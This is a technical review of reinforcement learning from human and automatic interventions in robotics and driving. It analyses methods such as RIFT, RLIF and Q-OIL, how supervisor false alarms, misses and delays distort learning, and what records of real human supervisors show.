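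Truncation also has a weakness. If the supervisor always stops the agent at the edge of some region, the agent never acts inside it, so V(s′) is a guess that no later experience corrects. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, take the opposite approach for agents that do have a task reward. They treat an interruption by an outside observer as a real ending, learn when interruptions are likely, and discount future reward accordingly. This suits an agent that will work under the same observer after training. For example, a passenger who stops an uncomfortable ride really does end it. Pronovost and colleagues test their policies without a supervisor, so interruptions are not part of the intended task.

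### Using the prior policy to break the tie

RIFT breaks ties by using what the agent could already do before any interventions. It works as follows:

1. Obtain a prior policy π₀, usually by copying demonstrations, and start the agent with it.
2. Run the agent under supervision. Label a step −1 if the supervisor stops the agent there and 0 otherwise.
3. Update the policy π to maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL[ π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ) ] ) ].
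4. Return to step 2 until the agent performs well enough.

The second term in step 3 penalises departures from the prior policy. The penalty grows when the agent often takes actions that the prior policy rarely takes, and ω sets its weight. For the update, Pronovost and colleagues use residual Q-learning, an existing algorithm that needs the prior policy's action probabilities but not the reward behind them. It therefore suits a copied policy, whose underlying reward is unknown.

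In the Lunar Lander experiments, the penalty was about 0.2 times the squared distance between the agent's action and the prior policy's, with each control ranging from −1 to 1. A difference of 0.5 in one control added a penalty of 0.05 per step, so twenty such steps were penalized about as much as one stop. Performance stayed nearly optimal when this weight, ω, varied by a factor of ten to a hundred, and the best value was smaller when the interventions were more informative.

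If some policy avoids intervention entirely, then as ω approaches zero, the agent prioritizes avoiding intervention (Theorem 1). Among the policies that avoid it, the agent chooses as if its reward were log π₀(a | s) plus a bonus for randomness, so the prior policy takes the place of the task reward. Training on interventions alone, with the usual bonus for randomness, corresponds to a reward of zero for actions that avoid intervention (Corollary 2). The agent then acts as randomly as it can without triggering an intervention.

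This may help explain why the lander stayed up. An agent that values acting randomly, both now and later, prefers places where the supervisor permits the most actions. The lander can do almost anything high up, but near the ground it must control its speed to avoid being stopped.

With a single state, the policy that maximises RIFT's objective has a simple form:

π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(−φ(a)/ω)

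Each intervention reduces the share of the action that triggered it, and the other actions keep their proportions relative to each other. The table shows the result under rule A for three prior policies, with ω close to zero.

| Prior policy | Task return of the prior | Interventions alone | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works 70%, other actions 10% each | 25 | 50 | 83 |
| All four actions 25% each | −87.5 | 50 | 50 |
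| Idles 70%, other actions 10% each | −35 | 50 | 17 |

Both methods remove Break. Training on interventions alone spreads the agent's time evenly across Work, Slow and Idle, whatever it did before. RIFT preserves the prior policy's preference among them, which helps if the prior mostly works and hurts if it mostly idles. The difference is even larger if the agent always takes its most likely action, as in the tests by Pronovost and colleagues. The prior that mostly works then leads to a return of 100, and the one that mostly idles leads to 0.

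### What the theory guarantees

Pronovost and colleagues describe RIFT as a provable improvement over the prior policy. The improvement they prove, in Lemma 2, is in the intervention rate. The policy that maximises RIFT's objective has a lower rate than the prior, unless the prior already has the lowest rate possible.

The proof compares the two policies by adding each one's interventions to its penalty for departing from the prior. The prior has no penalty, so any policy with a lower total must have fewer interventions. Such a policy exists whenever the prior isn't in the least-interrupted set, because moving a small distance from the prior towards that set reduces interventions in proportion to the distance, while the penalty rises more slowly at first.

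The argument works only if the penalty is strictly convex, which ensures that only one visitation distribution can be best. The published proof of strict convexity contains a sign error, treating a concave term as convex, but the property still holds for distributions an agent can produce. If the penalty were linear between two such distributions, the policies producing them would choose actions with the same probabilities in every state that both visit. Since both policies start from the same states, they would then visit the same states equally often, so the two distributions would be identical.

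Reducing interventions does not always raise the task return. Suppose the supervisor follows rule C, stopping Work one time in ten, and the prior policy works 97 per cent of the time and takes each of the other actions 1 per cent of the time. The prior policy's task return is 92.5. With ω = 0.1, RIFT raises the return to 96 by removing the breakages. With ω = 0.01, avoiding interventions matters more than staying close to the prior, so the agent divides its time between Slow and Idle, and its return falls to about 25. At both settings, the agent receives fewer interventions than the prior policy.

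Replacing the prior policy with another tie-breaker can't work for every task if the least-interrupted set contains at least two distributions (Proposition 3). The distribution that the tie-breaking rule selects and any other in the set must differ in how often they visit some state-action pair, so either a task that rewards that pair or one that penalises it makes the other distribution better. For example, if a supervisor lets a robot put a part in either the left or the right bin, any method of choosing a bin is wrong for some task.

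The proposition is easy to prove because the task can be anything, including one that nobody would want done. It shows that anything that breaks the tie correctly must contain information that the interventions lack. It isn't evidence against copying demonstrations, since those usually come from people trying to do the actual task.

Pronovost and colleagues tested this using a prior policy they had trained from scratch on the intervention signal alone, with a bonus for randomness. Although the prior landed in nearly half of its attempts, RIFT left its success rate almost unchanged. The prior had learned only to avoid interventions, so staying close to it gave the agent no new reason to land.

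Lemma 7, which bounds the loss of an agent that pursues a slightly wrong reward, also applies to RIFT, whose substitute reward is log π₀. It limits the loss per step to 2ε + log |A|, where ε is the largest error in the substitute reward and |A| is the number of actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1 per step, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. With three or more actions, the bound is always above 1 because log |A| is at least 1.10. With two actions, log |A| is 0.69, so ε must be below about 0.15. With continuous controls, as in the lander experiments, the number of actions is infinite, so the bound is infinite too.

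RIFT's condition on ε is a poor measure of whether the prior policy is good. Suppose that Work and Idle are the only actions left and their true rewards differ by 1. Only this difference matters, because adding a constant to the substitute reward is harmless when the process never ends. The prior's log probabilities match the difference exactly if it chooses Work e times as often as Idle, or 73 per cent of the time. A prior that works 99 per cent of the time would be much better in practice, and RIFT would leave it unchanged, losing only 0.01 per step. But its log probabilities differ by 4.6, which makes ε at least 1.8 and the bound about 4.3. The logarithmic term in the bound disappears if RIFT is compared with an agent that maximises the true task reward plus the same bonus for randomness, but the mismatch in ε remains. The case for RIFT therefore rests mainly on the simulations and on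 Theorem 1, which describes what the prior policy contributes but doesn't guarantee that it will be useful.

### Adding a progress term

The designers can also add a small task reward, so that the agent earns more by doing the task than by only avoiding intervention. Kendall and colleagues rewarded their car for forward speed until the safety driver took over, so standing still earned nothing. The car started from a random policy, so this approach needs no demonstrations. After 11 training episodes, which took 15 minutes, their best version drove the 250-metre test road without the safety driver taking over. The driver had to take over 11 times when the car drove straight at constant speed.

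The progress term also determines how much risk is worth taking. This reward included no separate penalty for an intervention, so the car lost only the speed it would have collected afterwards. If it drives at speed v and has a chance p of ending the episode on each step, its return is

v / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Kendall and colleagues used γ = 0.9. At that value, doubling the speed is worthwhile as long as it adds less than an 11 per cent chance of intervention on every step. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 1 per cent. They also ended the episode if the car went faster than 10 km/h, which limited how much reward it could gain by risking intervention for speed. They note that their reward also ignores any navigation goal, so in an open car park, driving in circles would earn as much as driving to a destination.

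Designers often get this balance wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed published rewards for self-driving cars. Of the nine for which it could calculate the necessary returns, seven gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays safely parked. A progress term can thus replace an agent that does nothing with one that does something worse. Raising the crash penalty may bring back the original problem, because an agent that still drives badly can correctly learn not to move. The paper suggests starting with a good enough policy or raising the penalty gradually as the agent improves.

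Potential shaping can't serve as the progress term, because it doesn't change the ranking of policies. Suppose a lander is 10 steps from the ground and the potential is minus the number of steps remaining. With γ = 0.99, landing collects a total discounted shaping reward of 10. Hovering at the same height collects 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step, which also adds up to a discounted total of 10 if the lander hovers forever, so the two remain tied. If the reward is instead 1 for each step closer to the ground, landing collects 9.6 and hovering collects 0. A progress term has to change the ranking of policies to break the tie, so the designers must be right about what counts as progress.

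Recent robot systems tend to define success with a task reward and use interventions to speed up learning. In *Res-HIL*, the agent receives 10 for completing the task and loses 2 for failing. Each of the first two interventions in an episode also subtracts 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 from the rewards for the three steps before it, starting with the nearest, so these penalties total at most about 0.2. On an easy peg-in-hole task, the full system reached 100 per cent success in 8 minutes. Without the intervention penalties, it reached 92 per cent and still needed regular help when training stopped at 30 minutes. Without the component that copies human actions, it reached only 20 per cent. Even small penalties can therefore be useful when another reward defines success, although copying human actions mattered more in this test.

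The measure of progress can be learned instead of written by the designers. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a system that learns one from human demonstrations and uses it to find the poor stretches of behaviour that led to an intervention. As with RIFT, the additional information comes from demonstrations, but here it is an estimate of how far the task has advanced. Such an estimate can distinguish a hovering lander from a landing one even if both are equally safe.

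The supervisor could also intervene when the agent isn't making progress. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a model to do this in place of a person, because it found slow, unproductive exploration to be a bigger problem in real robot training than catastrophic failures. People may do this without being told, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that they tend to step in when a robot's progress stalls. Such a supervisor would eventually stop a lander that stayed in the air.

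## When the supervisor errs

A supervisor can raise a false alarm and interrupt an acceptable action, miss an unacceptable one, or intervene some steps after the action that called for it. A supervisor may also apply a standard consistently but misjudge what the agent's actions are worth.

Some of these errors change which policies maximise the non-intervention reward. Others leave those policies in place but make them harder to find.

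| Error | Does it change the policies that maximise the proxy? | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms at the same rate everywhere | No, if the task never ends | Weaker signal, and less data if each alarm ends the episode |
| False alarms concentrated on some acceptable actions or states | Yes | |
| Missed mistakes | No, as long as each mistake still draws more interventions than acceptable actions do | Weaker signal |
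| Delay | No, as long as the intervention always comes | Blame falls on the wrong step |
| Poor judgement of value | Yes | |

### Equal and unequal error rates

Suppose a perfect supervisor would always stop unacceptable actions and never stop acceptable ones. The real supervisor raises false alarms at rate f and misses mistakes at rate m. The probability of intervention is then

φ′(s, a) = f + (1 − f − m) · φ(s, a),

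where φ is the perfect supervisor's rule. In a task without end, f adds the same number of interventions to every policy's total, f/(1 − γ), and the factor 1 − f − m rescales the rest. The ranking of policies survives if f + m is below 1, which allows for a very inattentive supervisor. One who misses 90 per cent of mistakes and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of acceptable actions still ranks policies correctly.

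The signal is only a twentieth as strong, though. The agent has to distinguish an action that draws interventions 10 per cent of the time from one that draws them 5 per cent. It needs about 220 trials of each before that difference exceeds two standard errors.

Unequal rates are more dangerous. Suppose the supervisor always stops Break, stops Work and Slow 10 per cent of the time because they involve fast movement, and stops Idle 5 per cent of the time. Over 100 discounted steps, working leads to 10 interventions and idling leads to 5, so the agent learns to idle and its task return is 0. In this one-state task, the agent learns to prefer a bad action to a good one whenever the supervisor stops the bad one less often. The size of the difference affects only how much data the agent needs to discover it.

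### A doorway that looks dangerous

With two states, the same reversal can happen even if the supervisor interrupts all actions in a state at the same rate. Suppose a delivery robot moves between a hall and a narrow doorway. In the hall it can circle or enter the doorway. In the doorway it can back out or go through. Going through delivers a parcel and returns the robot to the hall for the next one. Each delivery earns a task reward of 1, and nothing else earns a reward. The supervisor interrupts 2 per cent of actions in the hall and 10 per cent in the doorway, where the robot is close to the frame.

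| Policy | Task return | Expected discounted interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the doorway and go through | 49.7 | 6.0 |
| Circle in the hall | 0 | 2.0 |

The robot wrongly learns to circle in the hall instead of entering. The supervisor has no bias between those two actions there, but entering leads to a place where the supervisor is nervous. Differences between states would do no harm if they had the form of potential shaping, but this supervisor doesn't make up for the nervousness by being unusually calm when the robot leaves that place.

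A supervisor with a tolerance of 0.5 would not object to circling, since a single circuit delays the deliveries by one step and has a value gap of just under 0.5. Without false alarms, circling and delivering would tie for the maximum, but the false alarms break the tie in favour of circling. An undemanding supervisor is especially vulnerable to small biases because it leaves many policies tied, and a slight difference in false alarms can decide between them. If the supervisor caught even one circuit in ten, circling would draw 10 interventions and delivering would score higher.

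### When good policies draw interventions

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, work out how much such interruptions can cost an agent that does observe the task reward. Their supervisor is an automatic rule that estimates the probability of disaster if the agent takes an action and a backup policy then takes over. It intervenes when

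danger(s, a) − danger(s, backup's action) > η,

where η is a threshold. This difference is an advantage, measured in danger instead of reward. After an intervention, the backup policy steers the real machine to safety, but the agent's training record ends there with a reward of −1.

Task rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P(π) be the discounted probability that policy π ever draws an intervention, and let x be the amount by which training falls short of the best return in this modified problem. The learned policy π̂ then satisfies, for any comparison policy π,

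V^π(μ) − V^π̂(μ) ≤ 2P(π)/(1 − γ) + x

The proof compares returns in the real task with returns in training:

1. When π draws an intervention, its training record loses whatever it would have earned afterwards, at most 1/(1 − γ), and gains a penalty of 1. Its training return is therefore at most (1 + 1/(1 − γ)) · P(π) below its real return.
2. The learned policy's training return is at most x below that of π.
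3. The learned policy's real return is at least as high as its training return, because interventions only take reward away.

Adding these up gives the bound, with 1 + 1/(1 − γ) rounded up to 2/(1 − γ).

The same argument applies to random false alarms. Suppose the supervisor interrupts Work on one step in 100 and never interrupts Slow. With γ = 0.99, P is about 0.5 for an agent that always chooses Work, and the unrounded bound limits the loss to about 51. Always choosing Work has a training return of 49.2, because an intervention soon ends the record, while always choosing Slow has a training return of 50. The agent therefore chooses Slow and loses 50, close to the limit. If the supervisor interrupts Work on only one step in 1,000, the limit falls to about 9, and the agent still chooses Work.

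The task reward therefore keeps the damage from false alarms proportional to how often they affect good policies. An agent trained on interventions alone would abandon Work at either rate, as under rule C.

Comparing an action's danger with that of the backup's action also avoids some false alarms. A supervisor who reacts to absolute danger may stop every action in a risky state, including the least risky one. Wagener and colleagues point out that their rule doesn't intervene where the backup policy can't help, which lets the agent explore. In the doorway example, such a rule would stop neither action if both were equally risky.

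The safety guarantee requires every state to offer an action that draws no intervention. Otherwise, an agent might collect reward first and accept the penalty later. The advantage rule always meets this requirement, because the action with the lowest estimated danger is never more dangerous than the backup's. An external kill switch may not meet it, because stopping isn't one of the agent's actions.

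The supervisor's estimates also have to be very accurate. If each estimated probability of disaster can be wrong by 0.001, the guarantee on the final policy's probability of disaster loosens by up to 0.2 at γ = 0.99.

### How much the judge matters

Luo and colleagues tested the supervisor's judgement in three simulated tasks. In Adroit pen, a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a pen to a target position. In Walker2d and Hopper, a legged machine has to move forward. For each task, the researchers trained experts at three skill levels, and the same experts took control in every method they compared. Each run had 100 rounds of five trajectories.

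One supervisor used the value-based rule, with value estimates from a separate judge. Another intervened at random times. The table also includes HG-DAgger, which copies the expert's corrections, and behavioural cloning on the starting data. Scores are success rates for the pen task and normalised returns for the other two tasks, where a reference expert scores 100.

| Task | Expert level | RLIF, value-based | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger | Behavioural cloning |
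|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit pen | 90% | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 54.1 |
| Adroit pen | 40% | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 |
| Adroit pen | 10% | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 54.1 |
| Walker2d | 110% | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 44.5 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| Walker2d | 20% | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 44.5 |
| Hopper | 110% | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 64.8 |
| Hopper | 40% | 108.4 | 103.9 | 40.7 | 64.8 |
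| Hopper | 15% | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 64.8 |

Value-based timing beats random timing in every row, most clearly on Walker2d with the weakest expert. RLIF is not quite always the best method. HG-DAgger beat it with the best Walker2d expert, scoring 112.7 when the expert intervened at random and controlled 85 per cent of the steps.

The researchers then varied the judge on Walker2d by training its value estimates on data from policies of different quality.

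| Expert level | Judge from a 10% policy | Judge from a 60% policy | Judge from a 110% policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110% | 78.9 | 85.9 | 109.0 |
| 70% (labelled 40% in this test) | 38.8 | 71.2 | 99.7 |
| 20% | 33.6 | 66.8 | 102.9 |

The expert's skill hardly matters with the best judge but seems to matter a lot with the worst, although the margin in the top left cell is ±50. This is good evidence that sound timing can compensate for poor corrections. The results also show how much depends on the judge, since the two lowest scores are below the 44.5 that behavioural cloning achieved without any supervision, though these margins overlap too.

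One possible reason is that a supervisor who expects the machine to walk badly from now on also expects it to fall soon, whatever step it takes next. The supervisor then gives good and bad steps similar estimated values and has little basis for choosing when to intervene.

### What the starting data contribute

Random interventions should teach the agent nothing if they are equally likely after every action. Yet with random interventions, RLIF scored between 75 and 104 on Hopper, well above behavioural cloning. So the timing of interventions can't account for all of RLIF's performance.

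The expert trajectories in the starting data may explain this result. Every step in them had a reward of 0, the highest possible when interventions count as −1. The agent's own steps sometimes had a reward of −1, even when the supervisor intervened at random times. The agent could therefore earn more reward by acting like the expert, even if the timing of the interventions carried no information.

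The expert's takeovers have a similar effect. In the version with the most interventions, the agent kept control for only a step or two before the expert took over for 12 to 16 steps. The penalty falls on the agent's last step before a takeover, so a large share of the agent's steps are penalized and almost none of the expert's are. This should help the agent when the expert is good and mislead it when the expert is bad. On Walker2d with random interventions, scores did fall as the expert got worse, from 106.5 to 19.1.

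The gap between value-based and random interventions is a better measure of what the timing adds. It ranges from 36 to 47 points on the pen, from 2 to 84 on Walker2d and from 5 to 33 on Hopper. But the two supervisors also differ in how often the expert takes control, so even this gap doesn't isolate the effect of timing. A clearer test would remove the expert trajectories, or keep them and give every step a reward of 0.

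The benefit of well-timed interventions also depends on whether the learning algorithm can exploit them. Luo and colleagues ran both kinds of supervision with IQL, an algorithm designed to learn from fixed datasets. On average, value-based interventions still did better on the pen (43.3 against 35.6), but they did worse on Walker2d (38.5 against 50.4) and about the same on Hopper.

### False alarms that remove data

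Pronovost and colleagues added errors to the emergency stops in Lunar Lander. They compared training on interventions alone with RIFT, which also keeps the agent close to a prior policy. The table gives the share of successful landings at several error rates.

| Error rate | False alarms: interventions alone | False alarms: RIFT | Missed mistakes: interventions alone | Missed mistakes: RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
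| 0 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The rates for the two kinds of error are on different scales. The rate of missed mistakes is the chance that an unacceptable step goes unpunished, while the rate of false alarms is the chance of at least one during a whole successful flight. If a flight takes 200 steps, a false alarm rate of 0.99 means a false alarm on only 2.3 per cent of steps. The lander therefore tolerated a much higher per-step rate of missed mistakes than of false alarms.

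Missing a mistake only weakens the penalty. When the supervisor misses 99 per cent of unacceptable steps, the average penalty for each falls from 1 to 0.01. For RIFT, this has the same effect as making the pull towards the prior policy 100 times stronger relative to the intervention penalty. The supervisor is also more likely to catch a mistake the longer it continues. Over 100 unacceptable steps in a row, even this supervisor has a 63 per cent chance of intervening at least once.

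A false alarm ends the flight, so the agent learns nothing about what would have come next. If false alarms occur on 2.3 per cent of steps, half the flights end within about 30 steps and only one in 100 reaches step 200. Even an agent that flew perfectly would need about 10,000 flights to see 100 landings. Most of the data therefore come from the start of the task, although the hardest part is at the end.

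Because the researchers treat a stop as truncation, random false alarms lower the value of every action equally and don't change the best policy, so the fall in RIFT's success rate probably comes from missing data. A takeover would do less damage than a stop, because the agent can continue the episode once the supervisor hands back control.

The results for interventions alone, with margins between 0.14 and 0.24, are too noisy to show a clear trend as the false-alarm rate rises. RIFT's advantage is statistically significant up to a rate of 0.98, but at 0.99 the two methods are practically level, so the paper's description of the advantage as significant "even under extreme false alarms" does not hold at the highest rate.

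### Late interventions

In another test, Pronovost and colleagues delayed each stop by a fixed number of steps.

| Delay in steps | Interventions alone | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.99 |

Training on interventions alone got worse with short delays, though unevenly, and failed almost completely when the delay reached 32 steps. The real robot arm used by Luo and colleagues takes ten actions per second, so 4 steps take 0.4 seconds and 32 steps take 3.2 seconds.

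The failure occurs because the penalty goes to the wrong action, not because of discounting. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 32 steps away still counts for 72 per cent of its size. Suppose the agent with one state and four actions breaks something 10 per cent of the time, and the supervisor always reacts one step late. The penalty then goes to whatever the agent does next. Work, Slow, Idle and Break all appear to draw interventions 10 per cent of the time, so an algorithm that learns from individual steps can't distinguish between them. An agent that never breaks anything would still draw the fewest interventions, but this algorithm can't learn that.

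Larger tasks are easier in this respect because a mistake usually has lasting effects on the state. A lander that fired the wrong engine is still falling too fast a few steps later, so the learner can carry the penalty back through those states. After 32 steps, the connection between the mistake and the penalty may be too weak to use.

A delay can also change the best policy, because an agent that crashes quickly may end the episode before the supervisor reacts and so avoid the penalty. These experiments prevent this by placing the intervention on the last step in such cases. RIFT's steady performance shows how useful a good prior policy is when interventions are hard to interpret.

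*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) models delayed intervention with a supervisor who adds up the agent's errors over a window of recent steps and intervenes when the total exceeds a threshold α. A distracted or trusting supervisor has a higher threshold, but a serious error can still trigger an intervention at once.

This kind of lateness has the advantage of limiting how much an agent can lose while avoiding every intervention. Suppose the errors are value gaps, the window is 30 steps and α is 5.9. Break triggers an intervention immediately, Idle on the sixth occurrence within a window, and Slow on the twelfth. A supervisor that tolerated an error of 5.9 at each step would let the agent idle forever and lose 100. If the supervisor instead adds up the errors over the window, an agent that avoids all interventions can lose at most 5.9 in each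 block of 30 steps, or 5.9/(1 − 0.99³⁰) ≈ 23 in total. But the agent now needs to know its recent history, because whether an action triggers an intervention can depend on earlier errors.

Copying late corrections is also less effective, because they give few examples of how to avoid trouble. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on datasets of equal size. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

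One possible remedy is to penalise a longer stretch before each intervention, but this also penalises actions that were not at fault. When the researchers labelled all 30 steps before an intervention as bad, the agent performed poorly. Their own method, LfDI, learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of behaviour. After an intervention, the supervisor rates its lateness from 1 to 4. The method assumes that any stretch leading to an intervention has a higher total cost than any uninterrupted stretch under an equally strict or stricter supervisor. A single comparison doesn't identify which action was at fault, but comparing many stretches gradually narrows it down.

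In a simulated motorway test with human supervisors, LfDI crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of runs, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger. LfDI also learned from extra unsupervised driving, and without it the figure was 50 per cent. With preset ratings in place of the supervisors' own, it was 58 per cent. The comparisons weren't sufficient on their own, since LfDI crashed or left the road in 99 per cent of runs without an additional training term based on the expert's actions.

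*GAINS* (2026) addresses supervisors whose timing is inconsistent as well as late. Its learner estimates the distribution of returns for each action, not just the average, and explores pessimistically, giving more weight to bad outcomes. This should make the agent cautious where interventions are unpredictable. If it learned from interventions alone, the same caution could make it even more reluctant to enter a doorway where the supervisor is nervous. But *GAINS* also rewards completing the task, which gives the agent a reason to go through.

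## When people actually intervene

Most of the supervisors so far have been programs following a rule that researchers chose. The guarantees cover a human supervisor only if that person interrupts bad actions more often than good ones, leaves at least one good policy alone, and keeps to roughly the same rule throughout training. Records of people supervising robots, cars and coding agents offer some evidence on whether people meet these conditions.

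### Robots that stop making progress

The most detailed records come from Teegavarapu and colleagues. Eight people who already knew how to operate a robot remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, including lifting an object. They watched through two camera views as the arm learned, and could take control with a 3D mouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them.

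To score these steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, rewarding only success, and used its value estimates as V⋆ and Q⋆. They first compared the robot's action with the best available one, using the ratio Q⋆(s, a)/Q⋆(s, a⋆). This ratio was nearly the same whether or not the person stepped in. The change in value over the last k steps, V⋆(sₜ) − V⋆(sₜ₋ₖ), separated the two cases better. All eight participants tended to take over after the value had stopped rising or had fallen. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that people respond to a lack of progress over time, and that a rule based only on the current state and action, such as a fixed tolerance, is a poor description of when they intervene. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) is based on a similar intuition, that people step in when a robot has trouble entering a difficult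 part of the task and hand back control once it is through.

The finding is closer to the theory of value gaps than it sounds. If the only reward comes at the end, then until the robot succeeds, on average,

γᵏ V⋆(sₜ) = V⋆(sₜ₋ₖ) − (discounted sum of the value gaps over the last k steps)

Progress is therefore poor when value gaps have added up. A single gap is usually tiny. At γ = 0.99, which the study used, pausing for one step lowers the value by 1 per cent, which neither a person nor a learned value estimate is likely to detect reliably. People seem to behave more like the supervisor who adds up errors over a window. This helps training because such a supervisor limits how much an agent can lose by repeating a small lapse.

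The rule that the researchers fitted to the data is less reassuring. It gives one probability of intervention if the value has changed by less than a threshold over the last k steps, and another otherwise. The best fit used nine steps and a threshold of −0.158, so progress counts as stalled only if the value falls by more than 0.158. A robot that is 20 steps from success would have to slip back to about 41 steps away, which in nine steps probably means dropping something. A robot that stands still keeps the same value, so its probability of intervention is the same as that of a robot making perfect progress. An agent trained to avoid interventions under this rule would have no reason to prefer working to idling.

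People may well be stricter than the fitted rule, which predicts their behaviour only roughly. The table shows how well three rules predicted interventions in held-out data. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that happened, and recall is the share of actual interventions that the rule predicted.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
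| Robot's current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Little progress over recent steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress rule is the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions are wrong. The quality of the current action also does better than chance. The probabilities listed for the progress rule, 0.60 when progress has stalled and 0.38 otherwise, are hard to reconcile with the records, because a supervisor who used them on every step would intervene much more often than the participants did.

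The study's procedure may also have favoured its main result. According to its appendix, participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour to be unsuccessful or "making insufficient progress". If they were instructed to do this, the instructions partly produced the result.

Four people supervised six learning methods on two of the simulated tasks, for 48 runs. The researchers ranked the methods by final success and repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. With the progress rule, the ranking of all six methods was the same as with real people, a match that would happen by chance once in 720 orderings. With the rule based on the current action, HG-DAgger, the method that copies corrections, looked better than it did with real people. A simulated supervisor can therefore mislead researchers about which method works best, even if its individual decisions look reasonable.

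The records support the condition that people interrupt worse behaviour more often, if behaviour is judged over several steps rather than one. The study didn't measure how often people interrupt a policy that already does the task well. It also fitted one set of parameters to all participants and tasks, so it doesn't show whether individuals became stricter or more relaxed during training.

### Helpful timing and poor corrections

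The same records provide a direct test of the idea behind RLIF, that people are better at noticing mistakes than at correcting them. When only success is rewarded, an action's value is roughly γⁿ, where n is the number of steps still needed after taking it. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore converted each value into a number of steps and divided it by the number needed after the best action. The average ratio was 3.16 for the actions people took during interventions and 1.91 for their ordinary demonstrations, compared with 1, by definition, for the reference policy.

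Those averages look too high to take literally. From 20 steps away, a ratio of 3.16 would mean that one wrong action followed by perfect behaviour takes 63 steps, but undoing a wrong move should normally take only a step or two. The average may come largely from moments just before success, when a single extra step can double the ratio, or from errors in the learned values of actions that the reference policy seldom takes.

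Measuring the robot's progress over a whole takeover gives results that are easier to interpret. In 17 per cent of takeovers, the person brought the robot closer to success at least as fast as the reference policy would have. In 53 per cent, the robot got closer, but more slowly, and in 30 per cent it ended up further from success than when the person took over. The person's action was better than the one the robot was about to take in 52 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the participant, so many corrections replaced an action that was at least as good.

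Some disagreements arose because the task could be done well in more than one way. A person might steer the arm towards an object from the left while the policy was learning to grasp it from the right. An agent that copied the corrections would have mixed two incompatible approaches. By the end of training, the policies succeeded in about 70 to 80 per cent of attempts, and the reference values were higher for the policies' actions than for those people had taken in the same states.

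Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that corrections should guide exploration rather than serve as examples to copy closely. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the steps that the human controls. The bonus must not spread backwards to the steps before a takeover, or the agent would learn to value the mistakes that brought the human in. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping one value estimate with the bonus and one without, and using only the one without it to judge what comes next. When a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while a method that combined reinforcement learning with copying never succeeded.

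Q-OIL also receives a reward for success, so its results don't show what interventions can teach on their own. RLIF, which penalises the step before a takeover, failed to learn in the comparison with real supervisors. Training lasted only 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other, so a longer run might have ended differently.

### A human operator and a real robot

RLIF had done much better with a human supervisor in its original tests. Luo and colleagues had an expert user supervise a real robot arm on two tasks, fitting a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres and hooking a piece of cloth to pull it open. The arm worked from camera images, and the operator took control by touching a 3D mouse whenever the policy appeared to be doing badly. Training started with five imperfect demonstrations.

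The arm inserted the peg in 100 per cent of trials after six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes. It unfolded the cloth in 95 per cent of trials after seven rounds. These rates measure success at the task itself, so the agent learned more than how to avoid intervention by the operator.

Each figure comes from only 20 trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is 83 to 100 per cent if all 20 succeed, and 75 to nearly 100 per cent if 19 do. The trials therefore rule out a policy that succeeds half the time, but not one that fails once in eight attempts. They also don't show whether another operator, or a second training run with the same operator, would give a similar result.

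The length of training probably doesn't explain the contrast with the later failure either. At ten actions per second, 20 minutes is at most 12,000 steps, about the same as in the simulated comparison. The tasks, supervisors and starting data all differed, and any of these could be responsible.

The tests don't show how the operator decided when to intervene. Luo and colleagues didn't compare the operator's timing with the value of the robot's actions, or with interventions at random moments. In their simulations, random timing could also produce good scores when the starting data were good. The robot experiment is therefore evidence that the whole procedure can work with a person, but weaker evidence that it works because the person intervened at the right moments.

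### Fitting a model to one supervisor

If real supervisors don't follow the assumed rule, a learner could try to infer their rule from the data. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, do this with a model in which a person weighs the expected benefit of taking over against the effort. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what they expect the robot to do. The model works as follows:

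1. The person thinks of an action a they would take themselves, and is more likely to think of actions with a high value.
2. They compare it with the average value of what they expect the robot to do.
3. They intervene with probability Φ(Q(s, a) − expected value of the robot's action − c), where c is the cost of the effort.

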